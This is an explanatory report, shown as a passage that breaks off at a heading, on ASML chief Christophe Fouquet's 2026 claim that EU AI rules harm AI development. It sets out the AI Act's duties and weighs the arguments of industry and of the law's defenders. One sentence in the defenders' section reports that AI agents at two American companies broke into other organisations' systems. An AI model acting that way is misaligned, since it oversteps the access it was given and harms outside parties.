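# ASML chief Christophe Fouquet's claim that EU rules harm AI development

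## What Fouquet said, what ASML is, and what the AI Act requires

In May 2026 Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch company ASML, criticised the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in an interview with the news outlet Politico. He claimed that the rules are too strict and harm the development of AI, and that Europe risks losing its entrepreneurial potential. ASML builds the machines that print the world's most advanced computer chips and has the highest market value of any European company, so his views on technology policy get attention that few other managers receive. The main law among these rules is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets requirements for AI systems and models according to their risk.

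### The interview and its timing

National Review's *AI and the Regulatory Superpower* (2026), a column in the conservative American magazine, discussed the interview on 23 May and described it as recent. That places the interview close to 7 May, when negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political deal to delay and trim parts of the AI Act (the 2026 amendment). The EU formally adopted the amendment in June. When Fouquet's criticism reached the public, the 2024 text was still the law but lawmakers had already agreed to loosen it, so "too strict" could refer to either version.

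Fouquet had complained about EU rules before. Reuters' *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026) reports that on 5 May he joined six other chief executives in asking for simpler rules. Their article, which ASML also put on its own site, calls the rules "stifling, unnecessarily complex and often overlapping". The trade site AnySilicon records an appeal from some months earlier: "Redo regulation, undo regulation, stop red-taping every single thing." In June he turned to a different policy. Financial Times' *ASML chief warns EU against directing chip supplies* reports his warning that the EU should not intervene directly in semiconductor supply chains, because Europe will reduce its reliance on foreign technology only by building stronger companies. TechNews' *ASML 執行長籲歐盟停止「官僚干預」，扶植本土冠軍企業才是解方* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same interview, adds that he objects to "strategic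 projects" under bureaucratic direction, which he thinks could weaken Europe's capacity to build its own chip industry.

These statements show a settled view about the state's role in industry, which includes his criticism of the AI rules. That makes the May remark easier to interpret but harder to test, since a general dislike of red tape does not identify which duty in which law causes the harm. Fouquet's own statements on the third part of the claim, the loss of entrepreneurs, are also more mixed than the headline. He told the Swiss business school IMD that Europe was better placed than California to hold on to know-how, because engineers who come to California from around the world often go home and take their expertise with them, while ASML's workforce is "still very localized". He was talking about lithography engineers with long careers at one firm. Founders of AI start-ups are more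 mobile, so Europe could keep such engineers and still lose entrepreneurs.

### ASML

Manufacturers make a chip by building up billions of tiny switches on a piece of silicon, layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon disc with a light-sensitive coating, and later steps etch the pattern into the surface. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. ASML's older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) at best, while its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. They produce this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass both absorb it, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Finer lines allow more switches on the same area and reduce the energy needed for each calculation,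 and training large AI models requires both. Manufacturers can print somewhat finer lines with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and causes more defects. In practice, the leading AI processors, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia and others, can only be made with EUV machines, and ASML is the only company that supplies them. The Decoder's *ASML becomes the largest shareholder in Mistral AI* gives the reported price of one EUV machine as around $180 million. The newest generation, which includes the EXE:5200B, can print even finer lines. ASML's *In conversation with our CEO, Christophe Fouquet*, part of the annual report for 2025, lists the release of the first full-specification EXE:5200B to a customer among that year's milestones.

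The Financial Times called ASML Europe's most valuable company in June 2026, as did Jucan (2026) on 2 December in *Mutarea SUA care ar lovi cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*, a Romanian report on an American bill that could restrict the company's exports to China. ASML's customers are mostly in Asia and the United States, and DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe* reported that the company had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe in the year to date. However, 80% of its more than 5,000 suppliers are in Europe, according to IMD. In September 2025 ASML announced that it had invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose AI models founded in 2023, for a share of about 11%. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion in a round led by Samsung. Techzine's *ASML maintains stake in Mistral with 400 million* reports that ASML put in €400 million,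 enough to keep its holding at about 11%. Mistral's law firm Orrick (2026) values the company at more than €21 billion after that round, so ASML's stake, for which it paid €1.7 billion in total, is worth roughly €2.3 billion on paper.

ASML's business and its ties to Mistral affect how much weight Fouquet's testimony deserves, but they don't settle whether he is right. ASML sells lithography machines, and most of the AI Act does not apply to that business. US and Dutch export controls constrain it far more directly. The Act affects ASML mainly through the AI it uses in its offices and builds into its equipment, and through Mistral, whose models fall under one of the Act's chapters. Fouquet therefore has a closer view of an AI developer under EU rules than most industrial managers have, and he also has a financial interest in lighter rules.

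### How the AI Act works

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It is modelled on European product-safety law, under which a company that wants to sell a lift or a medical device in the EU has to show that the product meets certain requirements. The Act extends this approach to software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. How strict the duties are depends mainly on what a system is for. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, which proposed the law, distinguishes four levels of risk, from practices that the Act bans to systems with minimal or no risk, on which it places almost no duties. The Commission puts most AI systems in the lowest level, which matters for any claim that the Act burdens AI in general. A spam filter or a program that predicts when a machine part will wear out normally faces no specific duty.

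Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Lighter duties fall on the *deployer*, the company or public body that uses the system in its work. An American or Chinese provider that sells in the EU has the same duties as a French one, and so does a provider outside the EU whose system produces results for use in the EU. The Act's terms therefore do not put European developers at a disadvantage in their own market. But a young European company usually looks for its first customers at home and has to comply early, while an American competitor can grow large before it has to.

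Much depends on whether other countries copy the rules. Scholars call it the "Brussels effect" when companies and governments elsewhere end up following EU standards, as happened to some extent with data protection. If that happened with AI, European companies would have a head start in meeting duties that everyone would eventually face. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media, and Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, likewise concludes that the Act's influence abroad fits the theory poorly. So the duties may stay mostly European for some time.

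The AI Act does not cover systems and models that serve only scientific research, and it does not apply to research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. It also exempts systems for military, defence and national security purposes, a gap that the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement Spotlight Spring 2026* (2026) criticises. Under the research exemption, a laboratory in Eindhoven or Paris may build and test what it likes, subject to other laws such as those on personal data and copyright. The Act can therefore slow AI development only through its effect on the prospect of selling or deploying the result.

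### Banned practices

The 2024 text prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities
- social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
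- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions such as the search for abduction victims

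The 2026 amendment adds a ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

Few European start-ups will have wanted to build a social scoring system, but the AI Act's bans also stop some development in areas such as education. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* points out that software which adapts lessons to a student's results is legal in the EU but counts as high-risk, while software that infers the student's emotions is illegal, and that this blocks some pilot projects of a kind that schools elsewhere have explored. Whether one sees this as harm or as the law working as intended depends on whether one thinks schools should use software to infer children's emotions.

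### High-risk systems and their duties

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs a safety assessment by an outside body under EU law, as many medical devices, lifts and toys do. The second is when the system is used in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted.

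A small company that sells software for ranking job applications has a high-risk product, because the software profiles people and is used in hiring. Under the 2024 text, the company must identify foreseeable harms to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the product's life, reduce them, and test the result. Its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. In hiring, that includes checking whether records of past appointments would lead the software to mark down women or older applicants. The company must write technical documentation, make the software keep automatic logs, and tell employers in the instructions how accurate it is and where it fails. It must design the product so that a person can understand its output, overrule it and switch it off. The software must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity,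 and the company needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for meeting all these obligations.

Before the first sale, the company carries out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the product meets the requirements. The company does this itself for hiring software. An outside body generally assesses AI in products that already need outside assessment, and in some cases biometric systems. The company then signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark found on electrical goods, and enters the system in an EU database. Afterwards it must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days.

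The employer who buys the software has duties too. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and applicants that it is using the system. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

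None of these steps is unusual, and a careful producer would take several of them anyway. The burden comes from having to do all of them and document them in a form that an authority will accept. The Act makes some allowance for size. Small companies may use simplified documentation, and each member state must set up at least one *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme in which companies try out new systems under the authorities' guidance, with priority for start-ups.

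### Transparency duties

Some systems carry little risk except that people may not know what they are dealing with. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, a realistic imitation of real people, places or events, must disclose that it is artificial. The same rule applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties apply whether or not the system is high-risk.

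### General-purpose models

The Act's risk tiers are based on how AI is used, so general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, don't fit clearly into any one tier. The Act therefore gives their providers separate duties, which the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces. Every provider must keep technical documentation on the model, give companies that build on it the information they need to meet their own duties, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models, whose inner workings anyone may download, study and modify, are exempt from the first two duties unless their model falls into the stricter class described next.

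That class consists of models with what the Act terms *systemic risk*, meaning that their reach or capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes such risk when the computation used for training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, counting each individual addition or multiplication of numbers. Engineers commonly estimate the figure with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

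Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The threshold only creates a presumption. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may place a smaller model in the systemic-risk class on other grounds, such as its number of users.

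A provider above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and tampering. These duties apply to the handful of companies that can afford training runs on this scale. Most European AI companies build products on someone else's model, and this chapter will affect them only through the documentation it requires model providers to give them.

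### Fines

The maximum fine rises with the seriousness of the breach. It is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. It is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false or misleading information. The Commission, rather than the national authorities, fines providers of general-purpose models, up to a maximum of €15 million or 3%.

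For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the highest ceiling is €2.1 billion. When national authorities fine small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is instead the *lower* of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million that breaches the duties for high-risk systems therefore risks a fine of at most €300,000, rather than the €15 million the general rule would allow. Public debate about the Act tends to quote the large figures, which don't apply to the entrepreneurs in Fouquet's claim. A fine of 3% of turnover can still hurt a company that makes no profit, and the authorities can order a product off the market, which may be worse than any fine for a firm with a single product.

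### What applied in May 2026

The Act began to apply in stages to give companies and authorities time to prepare. The dates below are from the 2024 text.

| Start date | What starts to apply | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight bans; the duty of providers and deployers to see that their staff understand AI well enough | In application |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; national rules on fines | In application, but the Commission could not yet fine model providers |
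| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems in the eight areas; transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine model providers | Not yet in application |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products; duties for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | Not yet in application |

When Fouquet spoke, the high-risk chapter, the longest and most expensive part of the law, had not taken effect, so authorities could not enforce any duty under it against the company with the hiring software. Even on the original date, the chapter would not have covered every existing product. High-risk systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 fall under it only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a later deadline for systems that public authorities use.

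Fouquet could still be right, because a law can slow investment before it applies. Companies spend money on preparing, investors mark down a business whose future costs they cannot estimate, and a founder choosing between Amsterdam and San Francisco looks several years ahead. The product-safety laws and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018, were also fully in force. A manager who complains of overlapping rules may mean these as much as the AI Act. But the timing limits the evidence that could support his claim, because any harm the high-risk duties had done by May 2026 came from people anticipating them. Such harm is harder to measure than compliance costs and easier to confuse with the effects of other reasons for caution.

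### The questions inside the claim

Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank's analysis, reports critics' view that Europe's attachment to rules may deepen its industrial weaknesses and deter the investment and talent AI needs. Fouquet's version is blunter, but both versions combine several questions that need different kinds of evidence.

To find out whether the rules slow AI, researchers have to compare what happened under them with what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe a Europe without the AI Act, so they instead compare companies that a law affects with companies that it does not, or the years before and after an earlier law such as the GDPR. The answer may also depend on what "AI development" means. Training a large model, founding a company that builds on one and introducing AI in a factory are separate activities, and the Act treats them very differently.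 A rule could delay the introduction of AI in factories without affecting the training of large models.

How much the rules matter compared with other causes is a separate question, and perhaps the more important one for policy. Even if the AI Act slows European companies down, it may explain only a small part of Europe's gap with the United States. If scarce venture capital, a market split along national lines and expensive electricity explain most of the gap, repealing the Act would disappoint the people who now call for repeal. Fouquet's claim does not include an estimate of the harm, so it could be true even if the rules are a minor cause of the gap.

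The last question is whether the protection the rules provide justifies the burden they impose, and calling them "strict" implies a judgement on that as well as describing them. The Commission's case for the Act starts with the applicant who loses a job or a public benefit because of an automated decision that nobody can explain. Even people who agree on every figure may disagree about whether preventing some of those decisions justifies delaying some products. Evidence can narrow that disagreement, for instance by showing that a particular duty is very burdensome and prevents very little harm, or that a lighter duty would protect people equally well. People would still have to judge how much delay in a useful product is acceptable for the sake of a fairer decision about a loan.

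## The case that the rules hold European AI back

Many European executives and founders share Fouquet's view, and several have argued it in more detail than he has. They mostly ask for fewer and simpler laws and more time before the requirements take effect, and few want to abolish AI regulation.

### The seven chief executives' article

Fouquet signed the article of 5 May 2026 with the heads of the aircraft maker Airbus, the telecoms-equipment makers Ericsson and Nokia, the software company SAP, the engineering group Siemens, and Mistral. Newspapers in eight countries published it, and Ericsson's *Europe’s Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call* gives the same text under its joint title. Heise's *Wake-up call from industry* reports that negotiators on the 2026 amendment were due to resume talks the day after the article appeared, and that observers had expected them to stay deadlocked.

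The executives argue that digital technology is entering a new phase. For twenty years companies built the digital world, and now they will apply AI to factories, aircraft and telephone networks. European firms make much of this equipment, so they ought to have an advantage. In the executives' account they are wasting it, because Europe "is still debating regulation" more than three years after ChatGPT, while competitors elsewhere put AI into machines and robots. (Their own request for further changes does, of course, prolong that debate.)

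They want the rules to work as "agile guardrails" instead of "rigid, detailed requirements", but define neither term. The contrast suggests a law that sets the result, such as a robot that does not injure the people beside it, and lets the manufacturer choose the method. Their one specific demand on digital law is that companies be free to settle by contract how they share data, protect intellectual property and use AI in industry. This seems aimed more at the Data Act, an EU law on data from connected products that has applied since September 2025, than at the AI Act.

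Most of their other demands have little to do with AI law. In ASML's copy of the article, they ask for looser merger rules, more private capital, public support for flagship projects and a common trade strategy. They blame Europe's weakness on fragmented markets and subsidised foreign rivals as well as overlapping rules. They also asked for a permanent forum with political leaders, and by June the seven companies had formed a standing lobby group with direct access to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* reports criticism that this arrangement brings companies too close to policymaking.

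### Fouquet, Dassen and Busch

Fouquet went further than the joint article in a May interview in Antwerp, saying that the EU should scrap or revamp the AI Act (Reuters, *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market*). He said that the European market attracts people, but that they are "usually scared about the amount of regulation" and the complexity of doing anything there. He worried that red tape would leave Europe behind as industry adopts AI.

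In June Fouquet told the Financial Times that Europe must avoid regulations that drive promising companies abroad. He named slow permits, access to capital and the AI rules as obstacles to ASML's own business. His most concrete example was permits, which the AI Act does not affect: a factory in Europe takes about four years to build, partly because of planning constraints.

His Bloomberg interview the same month gives even less support to a claim about regulation. *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (Zafar, 2026) reported on it on 18 June. According to the transcript on Dailymotion, Fouquet judged Europe "quite behind" the United States and China because its AI industry has "a lot of holes" between ASML at one end and a large market of users at the other. He said the United States buys 80% of the world's advanced chips and China pushes the use of AI harder than any other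 country. He wanted Europe to start with strong industrial projects that use AI, then move on to chip design and finally to chip manufacturing. Regulation came up briefly, as one of the tools governments could use to make life easier for leading companies. The interview is good evidence that Fouquet sees a gap, but little evidence of how much of it he blames on the rules.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has also publicly criticised the EU's AI rules, in a speech that Haeck (2025) covered for Politico in October 2025 in *Dutch chips star exec slams EU for overregulating AI*. On another occasion, IO+ reported, Dassen said Silicon Valley attracts talent mainly because "all of the technology play is just there", which gives engineers many good employers to choose from. He wanted the region around Eindhoven to offer the same breadth of choice.

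Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, has been the most persistent and specific critic. In July 2025, he and SAP's chief, Christian Klein, called for a revision of the AI Act, which Busch described as one of the key reasons Europe is falling behind, according to Business Today's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025). In April 2026, at the Hannover trade fair, he said Siemens would put most of its €1 billion investment in industrial AI into the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden, and would give priority to the United States and China unless the EU changed course. "I can’t explain to my shareholders why I’m investing money" where rules hold the company back, he said in an interview carried by The Star's *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026). He thought the changes then under negotiation were too small to help much.

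The 2026 amendment did not satisfy the head of Siemens. In Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026), an interview from 23 November, he still called overregulation the biggest obstacle, especially at European level. He added that industrial AI needs little public money, since German companies will pay for it themselves and already own the data. If a company like Siemens has enough capital, a shortage of capital cannot explain its hesitation, and rules become a more plausible cause. This reasoning does not apply to start-ups, which usually have neither the money nor the data.

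### The founders' letters of 2025

Founders and investors had organised their own protest a year earlier. In June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a freeze on the AI Act's enforcement. Within days, Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted an open letter and collected nearly thirty signatures. Sifted published it on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). The signatories included Anton Osika of the software company Lovable, a senior executive of the AI video company Synthesia, and the investor Harry Stebbings. They warned of a "rushed ticking time bomb" and asked for a pause to produce a workable plan.

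Their complaint differs from the industrial groups'. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new health venture Elfcare, told Sifted that large companies "will probably be fine", because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff. She expected start-ups to struggle, move elsewhere or lose investors, and the market to become more concentrated as a result.

A larger group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, followed on 3 July with a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads the coalition. Fouquet signed the letter, as did Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and dozens of other companies. The letter lists "regulatory guardrails" among Europe's advantages and accepts that AI must be subject to simplified and practical regulation.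 Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission at first declined a general delay, but that November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

Together, these statements make a five-step causal argument: the EU legislated too early, the requirements become outdated, several laws cover the same product, the resulting uncertainty deters investors, and founders go elsewhere. The steps need to be examined separately because they rest on different facts, and some could be true while others are false.

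### Rules written before the technology settles

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said in Hannover that Brussels had designed its approach when the scale and scope of AI applications "were not even remotely anticipated".

Legislating early was a mistake only if waiting would have let lawmakers write clearly better rules and would have done little harm. It is plausible that the rules would have been clearly better, given how soon the EU reopened the law. The harm from waiting depends on the product. If an unregulated hiring program rejects thousands of applicants unfairly, few of them will find out or get redress. Waiting does less harm with factory machinery, because older safety laws already protect the workers who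 use it.

In April 2026 Siemens introduced the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes code for industrial automation, sets up configurations and checks its own output. Lawmakers could hardly have had such a product in mind in 2021. A camera that stops a press when a hand comes too close is plainly a safety component, which the AI Act can treat as high-risk. It is harder to say whether a program that writes the press's control code, perhaps including the part that stops it, is also a safety component, and a manufacturer will want legal advice before relying on either answer.

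### Requirements that age quickly

Busch estimates that the EU takes perhaps two years to pass an AI Act or a Data Act, and that AI models may advance six or eight times in the meantime. He told a group of European newspapers that the technology has often moved in another direction by the time the law takes effect, according to a summary of the interview in trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026). The AI Act took longer than he estimates, with more than three years between proposal and entry into force.

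Fast progress does not by itself make a rule obsolete. A duty to check whether hiring software disadvantages women makes as much sense for a 2026 model as for a 2021 one. A rule becomes outdated when it names a technical detail that changes and lawmakers cannot revise it in time. The computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk is such a detail, but the Act allows the Commission to adjust it without a new law. Most of the high-risk duties contain few numbers. They require an appropriate level of accuracy, for instance, and leave the specifics to technical standards. The executives' phrase "rigid, detailed requirements" therefore describes the paperwork better than the technical demands.

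Software updates make a stronger example. A company that sells a welding robot with a high-risk vision system might want to replace the underlying model twice a year. The Act requires a new assessment for any change that the company did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance. Systems that go on learning after sale are exempt if the provider planned and documented the changes in advance, but a provider cannot document a model that does not yet exist. The requirement therefore burdens unforeseen improvements most, and in a fast-moving field these may be the most valuable. The size of the burden depends on how often such changes affect compliance, and the executives' statements include no figure for that.

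### Several laws on one product

Industrial companies complain most often that the rules overlap. For example, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require a maker of engineering equipment to assess and address the risks of autonomous systems. If AI performs a safety function in the same machine, the 2024 text of the AI Act adds its own requirements for risk management, documentation and conformity assessment. If the machine is connected, the Data Act applies as well.

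Overlapping laws do harm if the additional law creates work without improving safety, or if the two laws conflict. Two laws can cover one product without either problem, as when a car has to meet both crash and emissions rules. The machinery case looks like duplication, because both laws require the manufacturer to identify how an autonomous machine could hurt someone and to prevent it. If a manufacturer could use a single assessment for both laws, it would lose little more than the time needed to match one set of headings to the other. If it needs separate files, separate experts and perhaps separate inspectors, the burden grows with every product it sells.

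The Data Act gives the user of a connected machine the right to the data it generates, and the right to have the manufacturer pass that data to a third party. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the machine only if a contract with the user allows it. A company that wants to train a model to predict when compressors fail, using readings from thousands of compressors at customers' plants, needs such a contract with every one of those customers. The GDPR does not apply to a compressor's temperature, so Busch's complaint that it is "complete nonsense" to treat machine data like personal data describes the law poorly if taken literally. But a manufacturer that needs permission before it can learn from the machines it makes may well feel that the two sets of rules are similar.

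### Legal uncertainty that deters investors

Investors can subtract a known compliance cost from a company's expected profit, but the company is harder to value when nobody can say whether its product will count as high-risk, which documents will satisfy the authorities, or when the duties will start. In their letter, quoted in Vestbee's *EU AI Act takes effect, and startups push back* (2025), the founders write that a "fragmented, unpredictable regulatory environment" will discourage investment. Patrick Van Eecke of the law firm Cooley likewise argued in SiliconANGLE (2025) that the law neglects certainty, which industry needs most.

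On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules began to apply on 2 August, so developers had just over three weeks to study the guide, although companies plan their hiring and data purchases months ahead. A start-up that sells diagnostic software to hospitals faces a similar problem if the technical standards for high-risk systems arrive late, because it has to design the product before it knows exactly what the assessor will look for.

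This step holds only if investors see more legal risk in Europe than in the alternatives, and care enough about it to change a decision. American start-ups can also face lawsuits and diverging state laws. Two of the proposed remedies would make the law less predictable for companies. A pause announced shortly before a deadline helps those that are not ready, but it prolongs everyone's uncertainty about the final rules. "Agile guardrails" would go out of date more slowly than detailed requirements, but companies would be less sure what they must do. Large manufacturers with legal departments may prefer that freedom, while a start-up with eight employees may be better off with a checklist. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia argued for a "harmonised baseline", fearing that member states would otherwise interpret the rules differently and split the single market.

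### Founders who start elsewhere

The last step in the argument links the burden on business to the entrepreneurial potential that Fouquet says is lost. Because the AI Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, moving abroad helps only if the founder also postpones selling to Europeans. A maker of warehouse robots could test and sell its first machines in Texas, improve them with the data and revenue from American customers, and deal with the European rules once it can afford a compliance team. The rules are the reason for such a move only if the founder would otherwise have preferred Europe or been close to indifferent. A founder who would have gone to California anyway, for the investors or the density of employers that Dassen described, is not evidence against the AI Act.

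Busch's investment plans are the closest thing to an industrial example, but their causes are hard to separate. Siemens has strong reasons to invest in the United States whatever the EU does. Its business there has profited from high demand for AI data centres, as trend.at notes. Markeviciute, in *Can Europe keep its industrial champions in the AI era?*, adds American tax cuts for domestic manufacturers and the threat of tariffs. Regulation may have been the deciding factor, and Busch knows his own motives better than outsiders do. But he also hopes to change the law, which gives him a reason to emphasise it when he explains Siemens's investments.

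In March 2025 Fouquet said that Europe's leading companies might leave without the support they need (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US*). But in September 2026 ASML itself broke ground on a major new production campus in the Netherlands (Sterling, *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion*). The campus makes ASML a weak example of the exodus Fouquet fears, though it does not refute the worry about founders, who can move more easily.

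### The objection from self-interest

Sceptics can discount what Fouquet says about AI rules because ASML part-owns Mistral, but its interest in chip sales is a weak reason to doubt him. ASML sells more machines when the world wants more AI chips, and it hardly matters to those sales whether Europeans develop the AI. The company makes only about 1% of its sales in Europe and about 80% in Asia. If EU rules push a data centre from Saxony to Texas, its operator will probably still buy processors made in Taiwan on ASML's machines.

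The stake in Mistral gives ASML a more direct interest, though a small one. ASML is worth more than Siemens, which is worth about €194 billion, so the stake of roughly €2.3 billion is at most a little over 1% of ASML's value. ASML also invested because it wanted to build Mistral's models into its own designs to improve its machines and software, according to IO+'s *Macron tours ASML as Europe chases chip sovereignty* (2026). That makes Fouquet an industrial user of AI as well as an investor, which is a reason to listen to him on adoption in factories.

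The objection has more force against the complaints about the Data Act. Siemens and SAP have fought that law since before its adoption. Fortune (2023) reported that Busch and Klein signed a letter asking the Commission to "pause and rethink" it. Markeviciute points out that large manufacturers hesitate to share their data with smaller companies or sell it to them, even when they have no plans to use it themselves. A duty to share may therefore disadvantage Siemens but give a young AI company the data it needs. The interests of an established manufacturer can thus differ from those of European AI as a whole.

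The best reply to the charge is that companies with opposed interests agree about the AI Act. Elf's prediction of a more concentrated market implies that large companies have some reason to like compliance rules if they are expensive enough to keep small rivals out. Yet large companies and founders signed similar appeals in the same week of 2025. Their agreement lends weight to the complaint about the AI Act, but not to the one about the Data Act, which the founders did not raise. However, all the signatories would have less work to do if the law changed.

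### The objection from vagueness

Neither the May article nor the July letter names a single legal provision, so anyone who wants to fix the problem can't tell from them which part of which law causes it. Fouquet's advice to scrap or revamp the AI Act could mean anything from a minor edit to repeal.

Siemens has given the most precise answer. In a position paper of 22 June 2026 on the Commission's proposals to simplify digital law, Siemens (2026) asks the EU to:

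- repeal the mandatory transfer of product data that the manufacturer has collected
- secure the manufacturer's right to use those data, especially to improve products and develop new digital business models
- protect trade secrets as the EU's existing directive on them defines them
- exempt industrial software that customers use over the internet from the rules on switching between providers, or at the very least exempt customised versions

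Each of these demands concerns the Data Act and is specific enough that a lawmaker could act on it and an economist could try to estimate its effect. Busch's demands in November also focused on the manufacturer's use of product data, trade secrets, and an end to the differing laws of 27 countries. Industry's most specific complaint about the AI Act itself is still its overlap with machinery law, which affects AI inside regulated products but not chatbots, hiring software or most start-ups.

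Defenders of the industrial view can answer that the laws do harm in combination. A company may find each of five laws reasonable and still give up on a product because it has to comply with all five. This is a fair description of how a small team runs out of time. But if no single article is to blame, the claim is harder to test, and lawmakers can't tell from it what to cut first. The combined burden would show up in total compliance costs, in the number of products that companies delay or withhold, and in where companies launch their products.

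## The case for keeping and enforcing the rules

Few defenders of the AI Act deny that compliance costs money, but they argue that the benefits to Europe are greater. They give four reasons: people will use AI more if they trust it, one European law is simpler than 27 national ones, individuals need protection from harmful uses, and the most powerful models can cause serious damage. A critic can accept some and reject others. The argument about powerful models was the most speculative until the summer of 2026, when AI agents at two American companies broke into other organisations' systems.

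### Trust and adoption

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, acknowledged at a conference in autumn 2026 that Washington opposes international AI rules for the sake of innovation, but argued that the right kind of regulation builds the trust innovation depends on (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, citing Politico). Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, had made the same argument two years earlier: "You need the regulation to create trust." Only 8% of EU companies used AI in 2023, and she wanted three quarters to use it, according to Science|Business' *EU is ‘losing the narrative battle’ over AI Act, says UN adviser* (2024).

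The AI Act could plausibly help careful developers by making buyers trust their products more. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can't see how carefully the developer chose the training data. If careful and careless products look alike, the hospital will offer the same low price for both or buy neither, and the careful developer can't recover the cost of the extra work. A legal minimum keeps the worst products off the market and gives the buyer some assurance about the rest. This should help a start-up more than Siemens, whose customers have known it for decades, so the founders who most fear the Act may also gain the most from any trust it creates.

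But trust will not raise adoption much if companies hold back for other reasons, such as price or a lack of skilled staff. A legal requirement also creates trust only if buyers believe that developers meet it, and Sioli's own defence of the Act gives them less reason to believe this. She said that companies mostly assess themselves and write down what a serious data scientist would do anyway. Self-assessment keeps costs low, but a buyer learns less from a developer's declaration about its own product than from an outside inspection.

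The industrial side doubts that the rules have helped at all. Meissner, quoted by the business school ESCP, thinks European progress such as Mistral's has come "despite the regulation". Neither side has much evidence yet. The high-risk duties that should reassure the hospital have not taken effect, so nobody can have observed whether they create trust. The transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. More than 180 organisations had already signed the code of practice on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That suggests many companies can accept this duty, but it does not show that labels make anyone more willing to use AI.

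### One law for 27 countries

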